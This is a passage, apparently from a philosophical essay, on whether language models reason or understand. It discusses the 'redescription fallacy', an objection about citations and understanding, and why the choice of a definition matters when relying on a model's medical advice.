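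Other arguments mix the two. Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for one of them, in which people infer that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore can't reason, because developers trained it to predict tokens. The training objective describes how the model was made, which isn't enough to establish what the finished network does. Kelly's objection also mixes the two. Experiments can show how often a model's citations support its claims, but not whether someone who can't give evidence for a claim understands it.

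A definition can still be better or worse for a purpose. If we want to know whether to rely on a model's advice about an unusual illness, as Queloz and Beckmann's account suggests we often do, it matters a great deal whether the model has captured how the disease works or only how doctors write about it, and the theory of reference matters much less.
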